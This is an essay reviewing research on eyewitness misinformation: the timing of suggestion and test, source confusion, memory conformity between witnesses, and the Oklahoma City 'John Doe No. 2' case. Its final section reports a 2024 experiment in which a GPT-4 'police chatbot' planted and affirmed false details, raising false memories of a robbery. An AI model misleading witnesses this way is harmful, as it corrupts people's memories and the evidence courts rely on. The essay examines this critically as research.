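A witness may see a stop sign and later read a report that mentions a yield sign. If she reads the report long after the event, her memory of the stop sign will be weaker. If she is tested long after reading it, her memory of where she read about the yield sign will be weaker. Either delay can make her easier to mislead. But she may also forget the yield sign, and then the report no longer affects what she says, so a longer delay doesn't necessarily produce a larger misinformation effect.

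### The 1978 timing experiment

Experiment 3, the largest of the 1978 experiments, tested the effect of timing. Loftus and colleagues showed 648 students the slides of the red car, then had them choose between the stop-sign slide and the yield-sign slide either immediately or after 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week. In the delayed groups, half the students filled in the questionnaire straight after the slides and half just before the test. The critical question mentioned the right sign for a third of the students, the wrong sign for another third, and neither sign for the control group. There were only 24 students for each combination of delay, questionnaire timing and question type.

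Memory for the sign did not last long. On the immediate test, up to 87% of the control group chose correctly, which under the guessing model means about three quarters of them remembered the sign. Within two days, the group was doing no better than chance.

Among misled students, the effect of delay depended on when they had read the false question. Those who read it straight after the slides scored well below 50% on an immediate test but about 50% on a test a week later. Loftus and colleagues thought that by then both the sign and the false question had faded from memory. Those who read it just before the test did worse the longer the delay after the slides. Averaged over the delays from 20 minutes to a week, 46% of the students misled early were correct, compared with 31.5% of those misled late. This 14.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it is barely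 statistically significant.

Loftus and colleagues suggested that a weaker memory is easier to alter. But by two days the control group had no detectable memory of the sign, so at the longer delays there was almost no memory to alter. Most of the students misled late would have been guessing if they hadn't read an answer in the questionnaire minutes earlier. If none of them remembered the sign, a score of 31.5% would mean that 37% followed the questionnaire and the rest guessed. If some did remember it, more than 37% of the others must have followed the questionnaire.

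We also have to compare the 46% and 31.5% with the scores of controls who filled in the questionnaire at the same time, because their accuracy varied with timing too. At 20 minutes and at one day, controls who answered the questionnaire early were about 15 points more accurate than those who answered it late. Loftus and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant, but their test result implies a gap of about 10 points over all four delays. On that estimate, the misinformation effect was only 4 or 5 points larger when the false question came late, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The experiment shows that people misled just before a test are the least accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that the late suggestion itself did more harm.

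Early questions may have helped the controls by making them go over the accident while they still remembered it, even though none of the questions was about the sign. *Timing moderates the effects of repeated suggestive interviewing of children's eyewitness memory* (2016) describes a similar result from Warren and Lane's 1995 study of 9-year-olds. An interview soon after a video improved the children's recall a week later, even if the interview contained some misleading information.

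### What the design could not separate

Each half of the 1978 experiment varied one interval and kept the other close to zero. When students answered the questionnaire soon after the event, the false question had less influence the longer they waited for the test. When they answered it just before the test, misled students were less accurate the more time had passed since the event. The comparison of early and late questionnaires at the same delay is harder to interpret than either trend, because it changes both intervals at once. The late question may have had more influence because memory of the sign had faded, or because the question was still fresh.

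The design also had no group for which both intervals were long. In a footnote, Loftus and colleagues considered a fuller design, which probably crossed all five lengths of one interval with all five of the other. That would have required 25 groups of 72 students, or 1,800 students, instead of the nine groups they used. They wrote that their colleagues were already distressed at how fast the experiments were using up the department's supply of participants.

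The same difficulty affects a study of pigeons by Harper and Garry, which Loftus describes. A pigeon pecked a colored light, later pecked a second light of the same color or a different one, and then had to pick the original color to get food. Like people, pigeons were easier to mislead when the second light came late in the period between the original and the test. Loftus takes this as evidence that demand characteristics do not explain the misinformation effect, since pigeons are not trying to please the experimenter. But moving the second light later both lengthens the delay after the original light and shortens the delay before the test, so the study can't show which delay matters.

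The online replication by Wiechert and colleagues followed the half of the 1978 design in which misinformation came late, with the false statements and the test together in the second session. It supports the finding that people are easily misled just before a test, but does not show whether earlier false statements would have misled them less.

### Confidence

The students in Experiment 3 also rated their confidence from 1 (sure) to 3 (guessing). Overall, they were more confident when right (an average of 1.92) than when wrong (2.18), but those who read about the wrong sign just before the test were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Reading anything about the sign, true or false, raised students' confidence.

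Participants' greater confidence in their wrong answers makes sense if those answers came from a questionnaire they had just read and the right ones came from a fading memory or a lucky guess. This timing should worry courts most, because a witness who reads a faulty report on the way to the police station may be surest of the details she got from it.

### A result in the other direction

In 1977 Dooling and Christiaansen had found the opposite effect. Their participants remembered a prose passage, and the later information was the name of a famous person. The name distorted memory more when it came before the retention interval than when it came afterwards. Loftus and colleagues noted that the sign was one peripheral detail, whereas people already knew a great deal about the famous person, but they could not find an appealing explanation for why this difference would reverse the result.

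Perhaps the two kinds of information fade at different rates. A student can forget a single phrase mentioning a yield sign within days. Someone who learns that a passage is about a famous person connects it to knowledge she will still have next month. As she forgets the passage's wording, that knowledge can fill the gaps, and the longer she has it in mind, the more it can shape what she remembers. If this is right, a false detail that fits what a witness already believes (that a certain neighbor is violent, for example) may gain influence during a delay, while an arbitrary detail such as a sign would lose it. Dooling and Christiaansen's result can't confirm this, because their task differed from the 1978 experiment in many other ways.

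### When the false detail comes late

The usual explanation for the power of late misinformation is discrepancy detection. A person whose memory has faded has little to compare the new information with. Loftus suggests that if a very long time passes between the event and the suggestion, the memory might be so weak that it is as if the person had never seen the event, and they may readily accept whatever they read.

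If weak memories are more vulnerable, a memory that was poor from the start should be as vulnerable as one that has faded over time. A 2014 sleep study by Frenda and colleagues, which Loftus and colleagues describe in their history of the misinformation effect, fits this. People saw a crime, such as a man breaking into a car, and some of them later received misinformation about it. Those who were short of sleep when they saw the crime formed more false memories. Missing sleep after the crime, but not during the misinformation, did not have the same effect. So a witness who was exhausted at the time may be as easy to mislead the next morning as a rested one is some days later, although the study did not measure how long a delay would match the effect of lost sleep.

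A late suggestion is not always more misleading than an early one, however. In Stephen Lindsay's 1990 experiment, participants knew that the account's details were wrong. Those who heard the account just before the test were better at leaving out its details than those who heard it soon after the slides. The students in the 1978 experiment had no such warning, and the questionnaire misled them more when they read it just before the test.

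Both results occur because people remember a recent account well. They can easily use its details to answer a question if they trust the account, or recognize and reject them if they know it is unreliable. The harm done by a late suggestion therefore depends partly on whether anyone has told the witness not to rely on it, which requires someone to know that the account is false.

### When the test comes late

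To isolate the effect of the interval between suggestion and test, a researcher has to present the false detail at a fixed time after the event and vary only the delay before the test. Frost, Ingraham and Wilson (2002), in *Why misinformation is more likely to be recognised over time*, did this in two experiments with 48 students each. The students saw McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides of the office theft, worked on a crossword for five minutes and read a narrative with two false details. Half of them took the test 10 minutes after starting the narrative, and the others took it a week after. They said whether they had seen each of several details, such as a Coca-Cola can, and then whether it had been in the slides and whether it had been in the narrative. They could say yes to both sources, and they were to leave a question blank if they didn't remember.

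In the second experiment, the researchers warned the students just before the test that parts of the narrative did not match the slides. These are the percentages of yes answers:

| Details and answers | Exp. 1, 10 minutes | Exp. 1, one week | Exp. 2, 10 minutes | Exp. 2, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detail, control items | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| False detail, misled items | 30 | 38 | 25 | 35 |
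| Misled items: "it was in the slides" | 11 | 25 | 8 | 22 |
| Misled items: "it was in the narrative" | 19 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| True detail, misled items | 46 | 33 | 45 | 28 |

Ten minutes after the narrative, students accepted the true detail more often than the false one. A week later they accepted the false one more often, in both experiments. Each percentage for misled items is based on about 48 answers, so the rise from 30% to 38% is about four answers. The gap between misled and control items also grew, but not by enough to rule out chance. Frost and colleagues report that acceptance of the false details rose significantly more than acceptance of brands and tools that were in neither the slides nor the narrative. This is true of the second experiment, but the test statistic they print for the first (2.61) is well below the roughly 4.06 needed for significance.

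The delay had a clearer effect on where people thought the detail came from. After 10 minutes, students who accepted a false detail mostly traced it to the narrative. After a week, they more often placed it in the slides, and that share more than doubled in both experiments, even among students who had been warned. Warned students had no reason to assume that a detail in the narrative had also been in the slides. Frost and colleagues conclude that the students had genuinely confused the source.

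Their explanation is that the two memories come to resemble each other. After a week, the memory of the slides has lost most of the visual detail that distinguished it from the memory of the narrative, which has not become more vivid.

*The suggestibility effect*, the University of Bristol's account of its own research, contrasts this kind of explanation with simple fading. If people forget where a detail came from merely because time has passed, errors should depend on the total time since the event, and people should do worse after 24 days than after 12. If errors depend on how distinctive the sources are, the time between the event and the false information should also matter. The Bristol researchers varied the delays between event, misinformation and test in one large study, and their account concludes that memories for events "do not simply fade away over time". Lindsay's experiment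 also supports distinctiveness, since both of his groups were tested two days after the slides and only the spacing and circumstances of the misleading account differed.

### Forgetting who said it

A person who forgets where a detail came from also forgets whether to trust it. Frost and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Underwood and Pezdek that tested this. Participants saw slides of a young woman baking a cake and of a man surveying a construction site, and then read accounts containing false details. The accounts supposedly came from a memory psychologist for some participants and from a four-year-old boy for others.

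People tested 10 minutes after reading the boy's version were wary of it, but those tested a month later accepted more of its false details. Acceptance of the psychologist's version was high from the start and changed little. The increase for the boy's version is what persuasion researchers call the sleeper effect, in which a message from a poor source becomes more persuasive over time because people remember the message but lose track of its source.

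The experiment suggests that a witness who rightly dismisses a rumor in March may remember it in April as a fact about the accident. Witnesses are often defended on the grounds that they can judge which bystanders and websites to believe, but judging correctly on the day may not prevent this later error. Asking a witness whether she believes everything she hears will not reveal the error.

Frost (2000), in *The quality of false memory over time*, examined how the same delay affects whether people feel that they remember a false detail or merely know it. According to Frost and colleagues, research of this kind found that people reported misinformation at similar or higher rates after relatively long delays compared with soon after exposure. Frost later described the delay as coming after the misinformation, so the study is evidence about the interval between suggestion and test, although Loftus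 and colleagues cite it as evidence that people accept misinformation more readily when it arrives long after the event.

### How a false report can outlast the effect

Other researchers have found that the misinformation effect shrinks over a week. Shah and Knott (2023), in *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, showed people three photographs online, of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant. Ten minutes later the participants answered questions that contained false details, such as a large pigeon on a hedge. They took one test ten minutes after that and another, on different details, a week later. The time between the photographs and the false details was always the same, so only the time between the false details and the test varied.

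Shah and Knott analyzed data from 46 people and distinguished two kinds of false detail. A major detail was something conspicuous that was not in the picture, like the pigeon. A minor detail contradicted something in the picture, for example by calling a woman's black top brown. After 10 minutes, people accepted major false details 53% of the time if they had appeared in the questions and 13% if they had not. After a week, the figures were 33% and 28%.

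The gap therefore fell from 40 points to 5, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 35 lost points, 20 came from the misled answers, because people accepted the suggested details less often, and 15 came from the control answers, because people more often accepted details that nobody had suggested to them. A third of the answers about suggested objects were still wrong after a week, but nearly as many would probably have been wrong without the suggestion.

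Two different things can persist, then: the false report and the misinformation effect. The guessing model for the standard test shows how they come apart. As before, *p* is the share of people who remember the original detail at the test, and *m* is the share of the others who follow the suggestion. If the suggestion damages no memories, controls report the false detail at a rate of (1 − *p*)/2, and misled people exceed that rate by the misinformation effect, (1 − *p*)*m*/2. Forgetting the event lowers *p*, which makes the effect larger. Forgetting the suggestion lowers *m*, which makes it smaller. Here are some invented figures:

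| Situation at the test | *p* | *m* | Controls' false reports | Misled people's false reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and suggestion both recent | 60% | 60% | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Event old, suggestion recent | 20% | 60% | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| Event and suggestion both old | 20% | 10% | 40% | 44% | 4 points |

From the top row to the bottom row, misled people's false reports rise from 32% to 44%, while the effect falls from 12 points to 4. A researcher who retested only the misled group would conclude that the false memory had lasted and even grown, although most of the errors by then came from ordinary forgetting.

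The design of the test matters here. Shah and Knott's participants had to guess if they didn't know the answer, so forgetting pushed controls towards the 50% that guessing produces. Frost and colleagues let people leave a question blank, and their control students almost never accepted the false details, even after a week. Their test is closer to a police interview, where a witness should be allowed to say that she doesn't know. Forgetting alone should produce fewer specific false details in an interview than it would in a forced-choice test, so a witness who volunteers one after a week is more likely to have got it from another source.

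This does not explain the whole disagreement, because the misled participants also changed in opposite directions. Over the week, acceptance of false details rose by 8 to 10 points in Frost and colleagues' experiments and fell by 20 in Shah and Knott's. Shah and Knott suggest that recent information is briefly more active in memory than older information, and that people are more likely to recall the original detail once this advantage wears off. That would also explain why the 1978 students who were misled early recovered. Shah and Knott's participants may have had stronger memories of the original details, since they had looked at each picture for 30 seconds, compared with five seconds for each slide of the office theft. Their test after 10 minutes may also have refreshed their memory of the pictures.

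### Upsetting events

For minor details, Shah and Knott found that the effect seemed to last in one case, the assault. After a week, about 48% of answers were false for misled details and about 34% for control details, compared with 56% and 34% a week earlier. The effect had disappeared for the cemetery (32% and 28%) and the restaurant (36% and 40%). Shah and Knott think arousal helps to fix memories in the mind, including the memory of a false detail that someone pictured while thinking about the assault. This would matter for the courts, since witnesses often testify about upsetting events.

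The evidence that the effect lasted longer for one kind of picture than another is weak. The difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), and there was only one picture of each kind, so anything unusual about the assault scene could have produced it. For major details, the effect faded with all three pictures.

An earlier study was less reassuring about delay. According to Shah and Knott, Porter and colleagues tested people in 2010 on positive and negative photographs, immediately and then either a week or a month later. Misled people were less accurate than controls at every point, and their accuracy fell more between a week and a month. Negative photographs made people more likely to accept major false details, both immediately and later. But participants took the same test more than once, so those who chose a wrong answer the first time may have remembered it the next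 time.

### Months and years

Some false reports last much longer. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2012 that false memories from a brief exposure to misinformation could persist for about a year and a half. Soldiers in the study by Lommen and colleagues reported an invented incident from Afghanistan seven months after an interviewer had mentioned it. These results show that a false detail can stay with someone. To find out how much of the misreporting the suggestion still causes, researchers have to retest a control group after the same delay, which Lommen and colleagues could not do. Studies that retest people a week after a chatbot has misled them need the same kind of control group.

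Long follow-ups also raise an ethical problem. Researchers normally tell participants about a deception at the end of the study, and a person who knows that the yield sign was invented is no longer in the same position as a misled witness. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that little research has tested whether debriefing fully removes the effects of the deception, so some participants may go home with a false memory. Effective debriefing would prevent this, but a later follow-up would then underestimate how long false details last in witnesses whom nobody has corrected.

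### Delay and lost memories

Most of the studies of delay above used tests on which people could choose the suggested detail. The modified test leaves that detail out, so it shows whether delay also makes a false detail more likely to damage the memory of the original. In *Detecting Memory Impairment With a Modified Test Procedure*, Belli, Windschitl and colleagues tested 288 people in four experiments, with a retention interval of either 15 minutes or five to seven days. Misled people did worse than controls only at the long intervals. Payne and colleagues list the long-interval scores as 67% for misled people against 75% for controls, and 70% against 80%. In the one short-delay experiment where scores were not near the maximum, misled people scored slightly higher than controls (85% against 80%).

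These experiments varied viewing time as well as delay. People forget a lot in a week, so Belli and colleagues showed each slide for 5 seconds to those with a long wait and for 0.3 seconds to those with a short one. This sensibly kept both groups' scores away from perfect and from chance, but the groups may have stored very different memories. The difference in their results could come from how well they had seen the slides.

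Payne and colleagues' pooled data offer only tentative support for Belli and colleagues. On average, across the comparisons Payne and colleagues list, misled people scored 7.4 points below controls when the test came a day or more after the event, and 2.6 points below when it came in the same session. Payne and colleagues were cautious about this difference because controls were also more accurate in the long-delay experiments (about 80% against 74%). Researchers who plan a long delay tend to use material that people will remember, and when people remember more, misleading information has more room to lower their scores.

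Most of that difference also comes from one group's five comparisons with children, which all used long delays and had by far the largest losses. Without them, the average loss is 2.8 points in the nine remaining long-delay comparisons and 2.6 points in the 30 short-delay ones, so the other comparisons show almost no link between delay and lost memory.

Carla Chandler's 1991 results even showed the opposite pattern. In five comparisons with a short delay, misled people averaged 74% correct and controls 82%. In four with a long delay, they averaged 78% and 79%. Misled people did no worse after the longer delay and may have done better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the false detail had erased the original, because an erased memory should not come back. It fits blocking, in which a recent detail temporarily gets in the way of the original.

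### The pooled evidence on both intervals

The 2026 meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* included retention interval among the conditions that might change the size of the effect. Its summary of results does not include an effect of delay, and neither did the summary in the first version.

That would not be surprising even if delay matters a great deal. With a retention interval of a week, someone may have read a false report an hour after the accident or an hour before the test, and the 1978 results suggest that misled people's accuracy differs between the two. If an analysis combines experiments with both timings, opposite trends can cancel out. Delay also lowers control accuracy, which the analysis treats as a separate condition, so part of delay's effect may already appear there.

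The effect of delay on a witness also depends on whether she has already answered questions about the event. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) report that an early test can make people more or less susceptible to misinformation, depending on the time between the misinformation and the final test.

This is the evidence for each combination of the two intervals. "Short" means minutes and "long" means a day or more.

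| Event-to-suggestion interval | Suggestion-to-test interval | What the evidence says |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Clear effect: 53% against 13% false answers for major details (Shah and Knott), 30% against 4% for office objects (Frost and colleagues) |
| Short | Long | Mixed: the effect nearly vanished in Shah and Knott and for students misled early in 1978, but false reports held steady or rose in Frost and colleagues, with more people placing the detail in the event |
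| Long | Short | Lowest accuracy: 31.5% correct in 1978, with high confidence in wrong answers, though Lindsay's participants could mostly reject the details once they knew the account was wrong |
| Long | Long | Little evidence: 26% of soldiers reported an invented event seven months after the suggestion (Lommen and colleagues), with no control group |

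## Is it irrational to let later information into memory?

Psychologists usually treat the misinformation effect as a fault in memory. But someone who has half forgotten an accident and then reads a careful account of it would often do well to trust the account over her own impression. Some philosophers argue that it can even be reasonable for her memory to absorb the account, so that she later remembers its details as things she saw.

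### The case for absorbing what others say

*The information effect* (Michaelian, 2011) begins with a case in which the later information is true. A woman mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign. Someone then asks her a question that takes a stop sign for granted, and when she later thinks back to the accident, she remembers a stop sign. Her belief is now true, but it may not seem to be knowledge, because she was only lucky. If the question had mentioned some other sign, she would probably have remembered that instead. Bertrand Russell described a similar case, in which a person looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time.

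Michaelian rejects the comparison with the stopped clock. He borrows the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's definition of luck, on which a true belief is lucky if the person would have formed a false one in most very similar situations. Someone who looks at the stopped clock a few minutes later gets the wrong time, but someone who hears about an accident from a bystander usually gets the truth, because people tend to be honest and to know what they are talking about. The woman is therefore more like someone reading a working clock. Michaelian adds that remembering always involves some rebuilding, and that people constantly hear true things about events they attended. If absorbing these things undermined knowledge, people would know far less about their own pasts than they suppose.

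If this is right, later information should usually improve memory outside the laboratory, as it did when Loftus's question mentioned a real stop sign. The argument is weakest where it moves from honesty to accuracy. Michaelian relies on studies of everyday lying, which show how often people mean to tell the truth, but an honest bystander may have seen the sign no better than the woman did. Michaelian acknowledges that the argument assumes competent speakers, and defends this on general grounds without figures for how often bystanders are right. The argument also covers only direct human communication, because it depends on evidence about how often people deceive each other, so it can't simply be extended to details from a chatbot.

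Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, make the more modest claim that the process of absorbing later information into memory helps people gain other knowledge, even when the memory itself is false. They take no position on whether this process produces mostly true memories. In one of their examples, a new colleague avoids your eye in a hallway, and you later learn that his father is seriously ill. You may then remember him as having looked distressed. You may not have noticed any distress at the time, but the memory gives you a better idea of how he will treat you in future.

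This benefit may not require a changed memory. You could remember that he looked away, remember separately what you heard about his father, and judge him just as well. Changing the memory helps mainly if you would otherwise have forgotten the explanation. But Puddifoot and Bortolotti are right that the experiments, however many there are, can't show how often later information is false in ordinary life. Researchers supply false details because those are easy to trace in people's answers.

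### When the source is better than the memory

Whether a person should accept a detail that conflicts with her memory depends on which is more likely to be right. Suppose the sign was either a stop sign or a yield sign. Her memory is right with probability *r*, a newspaper report is right with probability *s*, and their errors are unrelated. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that her memory is right and the report wrong is *r*(1 − *s*), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − *r*)*s*. So, given that they disagree, the chance that her memory is right is

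*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s*].

In the 1978 timing experiment, the control group's accuracy fell from as much as 87% to about 50% within two days. If *r* is 0.87 and the report is right 90% of the time, her memory has a 43% chance of being right when they disagree. If *r* has fallen to 0.55, the chance is 12%. This table gives the same chance for other sources:

| Memory is right | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 70% of the time | Source right 50% of the time |
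|---|---|---|---|
| 87% of the time | 43% | 74% | 87% |
| 70% of the time | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| 55% of the time | 12% | 34% | 55% |

She should go with whichever is more reliable, and as her memory fades that will increasingly be the report.

But the 87% is an average across students who remembered the sign and students who guessed. A student who knows she remembers it clearly might put *r* at 98%. She should keep her own answer even against the 90% report, because it has an 84% chance of being right. A student who knows she is guessing should follow the report, as McCloskey and Zaragoza thought many misled people were doing. For the critical detail in a misinformation experiment, *s* is zero, because the researcher made the detail false. But the participants don't know that, and a narrative that is accurate in nearly every other detail looks reliable to them, so believing it is not bad judgment.

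### What a court wants from a witness

A court needs a witness to say what she saw, which only she can do, rather than give her best guess about the sign. It can read the newspaper report and call the bystander itself. Michaelian accepts that people, including courts, trust a witness's memory only if it is "really hers", but the argument is about whether her belief counts as knowledge. She could know that there was a stop sign and still be a poor witness to it. Puddifoot and Bortolotti add that even when a borrowed detail is accurate, she falsely believes that she remembers it.

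Michaelian distinguishes the reliability of memory, which is the share of its beliefs that are true, from its power, which is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Taking in mostly accurate information can raise power while lowering reliability, though it is supposed to improve both. Suppose a witness answers six questions out of ten from memory, gets five right and says she doesn't know the other four. She then absorbs answers to those four from a source that is right three times in four, so she now answers all ten and gets eight right. Her power has risen from 50% to 80%, but her reliability has fallen from 83% to 80%. This is a good exchange in daily life, but a court might reasonably prefer that she answer "I don't know" to those four questions.

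The calculation above also assumes that she can weigh her memory and the report as separate pieces of evidence, which she can't do once she has mistaken the source of a detail. If the newspaper prints a correction, she won't know that it applies to her memory. Gabbert, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses*, describe a study by Helen Paterson and colleagues in which people discussed a mock crime with someone who had seen a slightly different version. A week later, participants gave statements and then marked where each detail had come from. They correctly identified the source of 43% of the details that only their partner had supplied. This result is awkward for Michaelian's (2012) argument, in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, that memory is reliable largely because people monitor their own memories.

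A witness may also be wrong about how reliable the source is. Gabbert, Memon and Wright showed pairs of people a series of drawings for the same length of time, but told one member of each pair that she had seen them for twice as long as the other. People who believed they had seen the drawings for less time were more likely to adopt their partner's details. Deferring to someone who had a better view is sensible, but neither partner had one. People also treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, so a confident bystander has more influence than a hesitant one. Suppose a witness whose memory is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions thinks a bystander is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, she will think her own answer has only a 21% chance of being right. If the bystander is actually guessing, the chance is 70%.

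### Witnesses who have talked

Borrowing a detail from another witness does harm when a court compares their accounts, even if the detail is accurate, because agreement is much weaker evidence when the witnesses did not reach their answers separately. Suppose two witnesses are each right 80% of the time about whether a sign was a stop sign or a yield sign, and the two signs were equally likely to begin with. If they answer independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1. If one copied the other, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for a single witness. If there is an even chance that one copied the other, the odds are 6 to 1.

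Copying also hides disagreement. If these two witnesses answered separately, they would contradict each other 32% of the time, and the court would then know that one of them was wrong.

A court can learn less from two witnesses when one borrows the other's answer, even if borrowing makes her more accurate. Suppose the first witness is right 80% of the time and the second 60%. If they independently give the same answer, the odds that they are right are 6 to 1. If the second adopts the first one's answer, her own accuracy rises to 80%, but the odds fall to 4 to 1. This loss could occur even if Michaelian is right about each person's memory.

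When witnesses' accounts become alike because they have talked, psychologists call it memory conformity. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan measured it in *Memory conformity* (2003). They showed the members of each pair the same crime filmed from different angles, so that each could see something the other could not. After the pairs had talked, each person took a memory test alone, and 71% reported at least one of two details that they could have learned only from their partner. If both details were equally likely to be picked up, independently of each other, each had about a 46% chance of being reported. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

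Gabbert and colleagues call these details erroneous, but both films showed the same sequence of events, so the details were presumably true of the crime. The participants gave a fuller account of what happened but a false account of what they had seen. Ito and colleagues later found similar borrowing in ten countries.

Wright, Memon and colleagues note in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* that a witness who repeats a partner's detail may remember it, believe it or only be going along with the partner. Which of these is true affects whether a private interview will bring back the witness's own account. In all three cases, though, the witness's report of that detail is not independent of the partner's, which matters to a court counting how many people saw something.

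Witnesses often talk to each other. In an Australian survey of students who had seen a crime with others present, 86% said they had discussed it with another witness. In a British survey of people who had viewed police lineups, most had seen the crime with other people, and more than half of those had talked about it. Such conversations can spread false details, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

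### The second man in Oklahoma City

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. Memon and Wright (1999), in *Eyewitness testimony and the Oklahoma bombing*, examined the search for his supposed accomplice. Three employees were present when McVeigh rented the truck from a body shop in Kansas. One said with some confidence that a second man had come with him. The other two at first thought McVeigh had been alone, but later also reported a second man. They admitted in testimony that they had discussed their memories before investigators questioned them.

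The FBI circulated sketches of the man, known as John Doe No. 2, and later concluded that he was Todd Bunting, a soldier who had nothing to do with the bombing. Bunting had come to the shop the day before McVeigh, according to an early press report, or the day after, according to later accounts. The confident employee eventually acknowledged that he might have been remembering another customer. Three independent witnesses who were each right 80% of the time would have made the second man a near certainty, at 64 to 1, but three who all relied on one man's memory provided no more evidence than he did alone.

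Wright had found something similar in an experiment published in 2000. Pairs of people looked through picture stories of a crime that were identical except that only one included an accomplice. After talking, most pairs agreed on whether there had been an accomplice, and the more confident person tended to persuade the other. But the Oklahoma City case had no control group. The other two employees may have met Bunting as well and confused the two visits on their own. What investigators told the confident employee may also have contributed to his change of mind.

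A county grand jury later heard 117 witnesses over 18 months. It found no evidence of further conspirators but would not rule them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Finds No Oklahoma City Blast Cover-Up*. The 1995 Blog's *Recalling John Doe No. 2, phantom suspect of the 1995 OKC bombing* (2019) reports that 26 of the witnesses said they had seen someone resembling the second man. Their descriptions disagreed, putting his height anywhere from 5 feet 3 to 6 feet 3 and his hair as dark blond, red, brown or black. The sketches had been in the news, so the sightings were probably not independent.

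The murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003 is a clearer example, because surveillance cameras had filmed the killer. Witnesses waited together in a small room, where one of them mentioned a camouflage-patterned military jacket. Several then described the jacket to investigators, and the police put it in a national alert. The footage showed the killer wearing a gray hooded sweatshirt.

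When a borrowed detail turns out to be false, a court may also trust the witness too little. The "overcritical juror" argument in *Re-evaluating the Credibility of Eyewitness Testimony* (2018) is that jurors who catch a witness in one error tend to conclude that she is lying or remembers little, and discount the rest of her testimony. In experiments, mock jurors did this even when the error was trivial. If the error came from misinformation, the rest of her account may be sound.

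Something similar happened before McVeigh's trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘John Doe No. 2’ Officially Eliminated as Bomb Suspect* (1995), Bob Elliott of the body shop had helped make a sketch of McVeigh that proved highly accurate. McVeigh's lawyer used the confusion over the second man to question whether Elliott could truthfully place McVeigh in the shop at all. This inference was too strong, since a mistake about one customer is only weak evidence against Elliott's memory of another whose face he remembered well. But jurors could reasonably trust him a little less. People who remember an event poorly are easier to mislead, so a borrowed detail is some evidence that the witness's own memory of that part of the event was weak.

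## What happens when an AI system interviews a witness?

A chatbot that questions a witness can introduce a false detail the same way a careless police officer can, by assuming it in a question or by confirming a wrong answer. Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues report the main experiment on this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024).

### The robbery experiment

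Chan and colleagues showed 200 people recruited online a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store. The participants then played Pac-Man for a few minutes, and the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions at this stage. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which simply went on to the next question after each answer. The fourth group got them from a generative chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

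Five of the 25 questions presupposed something false, like Loftus's question about the barn. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers had dropped off the car, although they had come on foot. The other four presupposed a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

After another short break, all four groups answered 25 test questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Chan and colleagues counted any answer above 4 to the five critical questions as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again. These are the percentages of false answers to the critical questions:

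| Group | Same day | A week later | Gap from control, same day | Gap from control, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 | | |
| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |

The 36.4% is a share of answers, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. People in the generative group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, but the average does not show how many accepted none.

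The study's design splits the 25.6-point gap on the first day into three parts. Misleading questions on a form raised false reports by 10.8 points. Putting the same questions through a scripted chatbot added 5.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The generative chatbot's comments added another 9.6 points, about as much as the misleading questions themselves.

Comparison with the control group somewhat overstates the harm done by the false details. The control group had no interview, so its members probably took the test sooner, while the video was fresher in their minds. Nobody had asked them about the robbery either, and merely being asked about an absent object may raise later false reports of it, as in Loftus's baby-carriage experiment. A better control group would have answered 25 questions with nothing false in them.

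### A week later

Chan and colleagues report that the false memories from the generative chatbot remained constant over the week. That group's rate of false answers was 36.4% on the first day and 36.8% a week later. But the control group's rate nearly doubled, so the gap between the groups fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The generative group's rate went from more than three times the control group's to less than twice.

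The misinformation effect therefore shrank by about a third while the false reports held steady, much as in the experiments on delay without AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's false details were more stable because people had taken them in more deeply. The false details people accepted could also have changed while the total stayed the same. Over the week, the control group came to accept about one in nine of the false details it had at first rejected. If the generative group had done the same and kept every false detail it had already accepted, its rate would have risen to about 43%. Since its rate held steady, either people stopped accepting some of the chatbot's details and made ordinary errors instead, or those who had resisted the chatbot had better memories than most.

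After a week, the generative group still did reliably worse than the control group, but its differences from the survey group (7.6 points) and the scripted chatbot group (8.4 points) could have been due to chance. The gap with the scripted chatbot group had hardly shrunk from 9.6 points on the first day, so the generative chatbot's comments may well have had a lasting effect that groups of 50 were too small to confirm.

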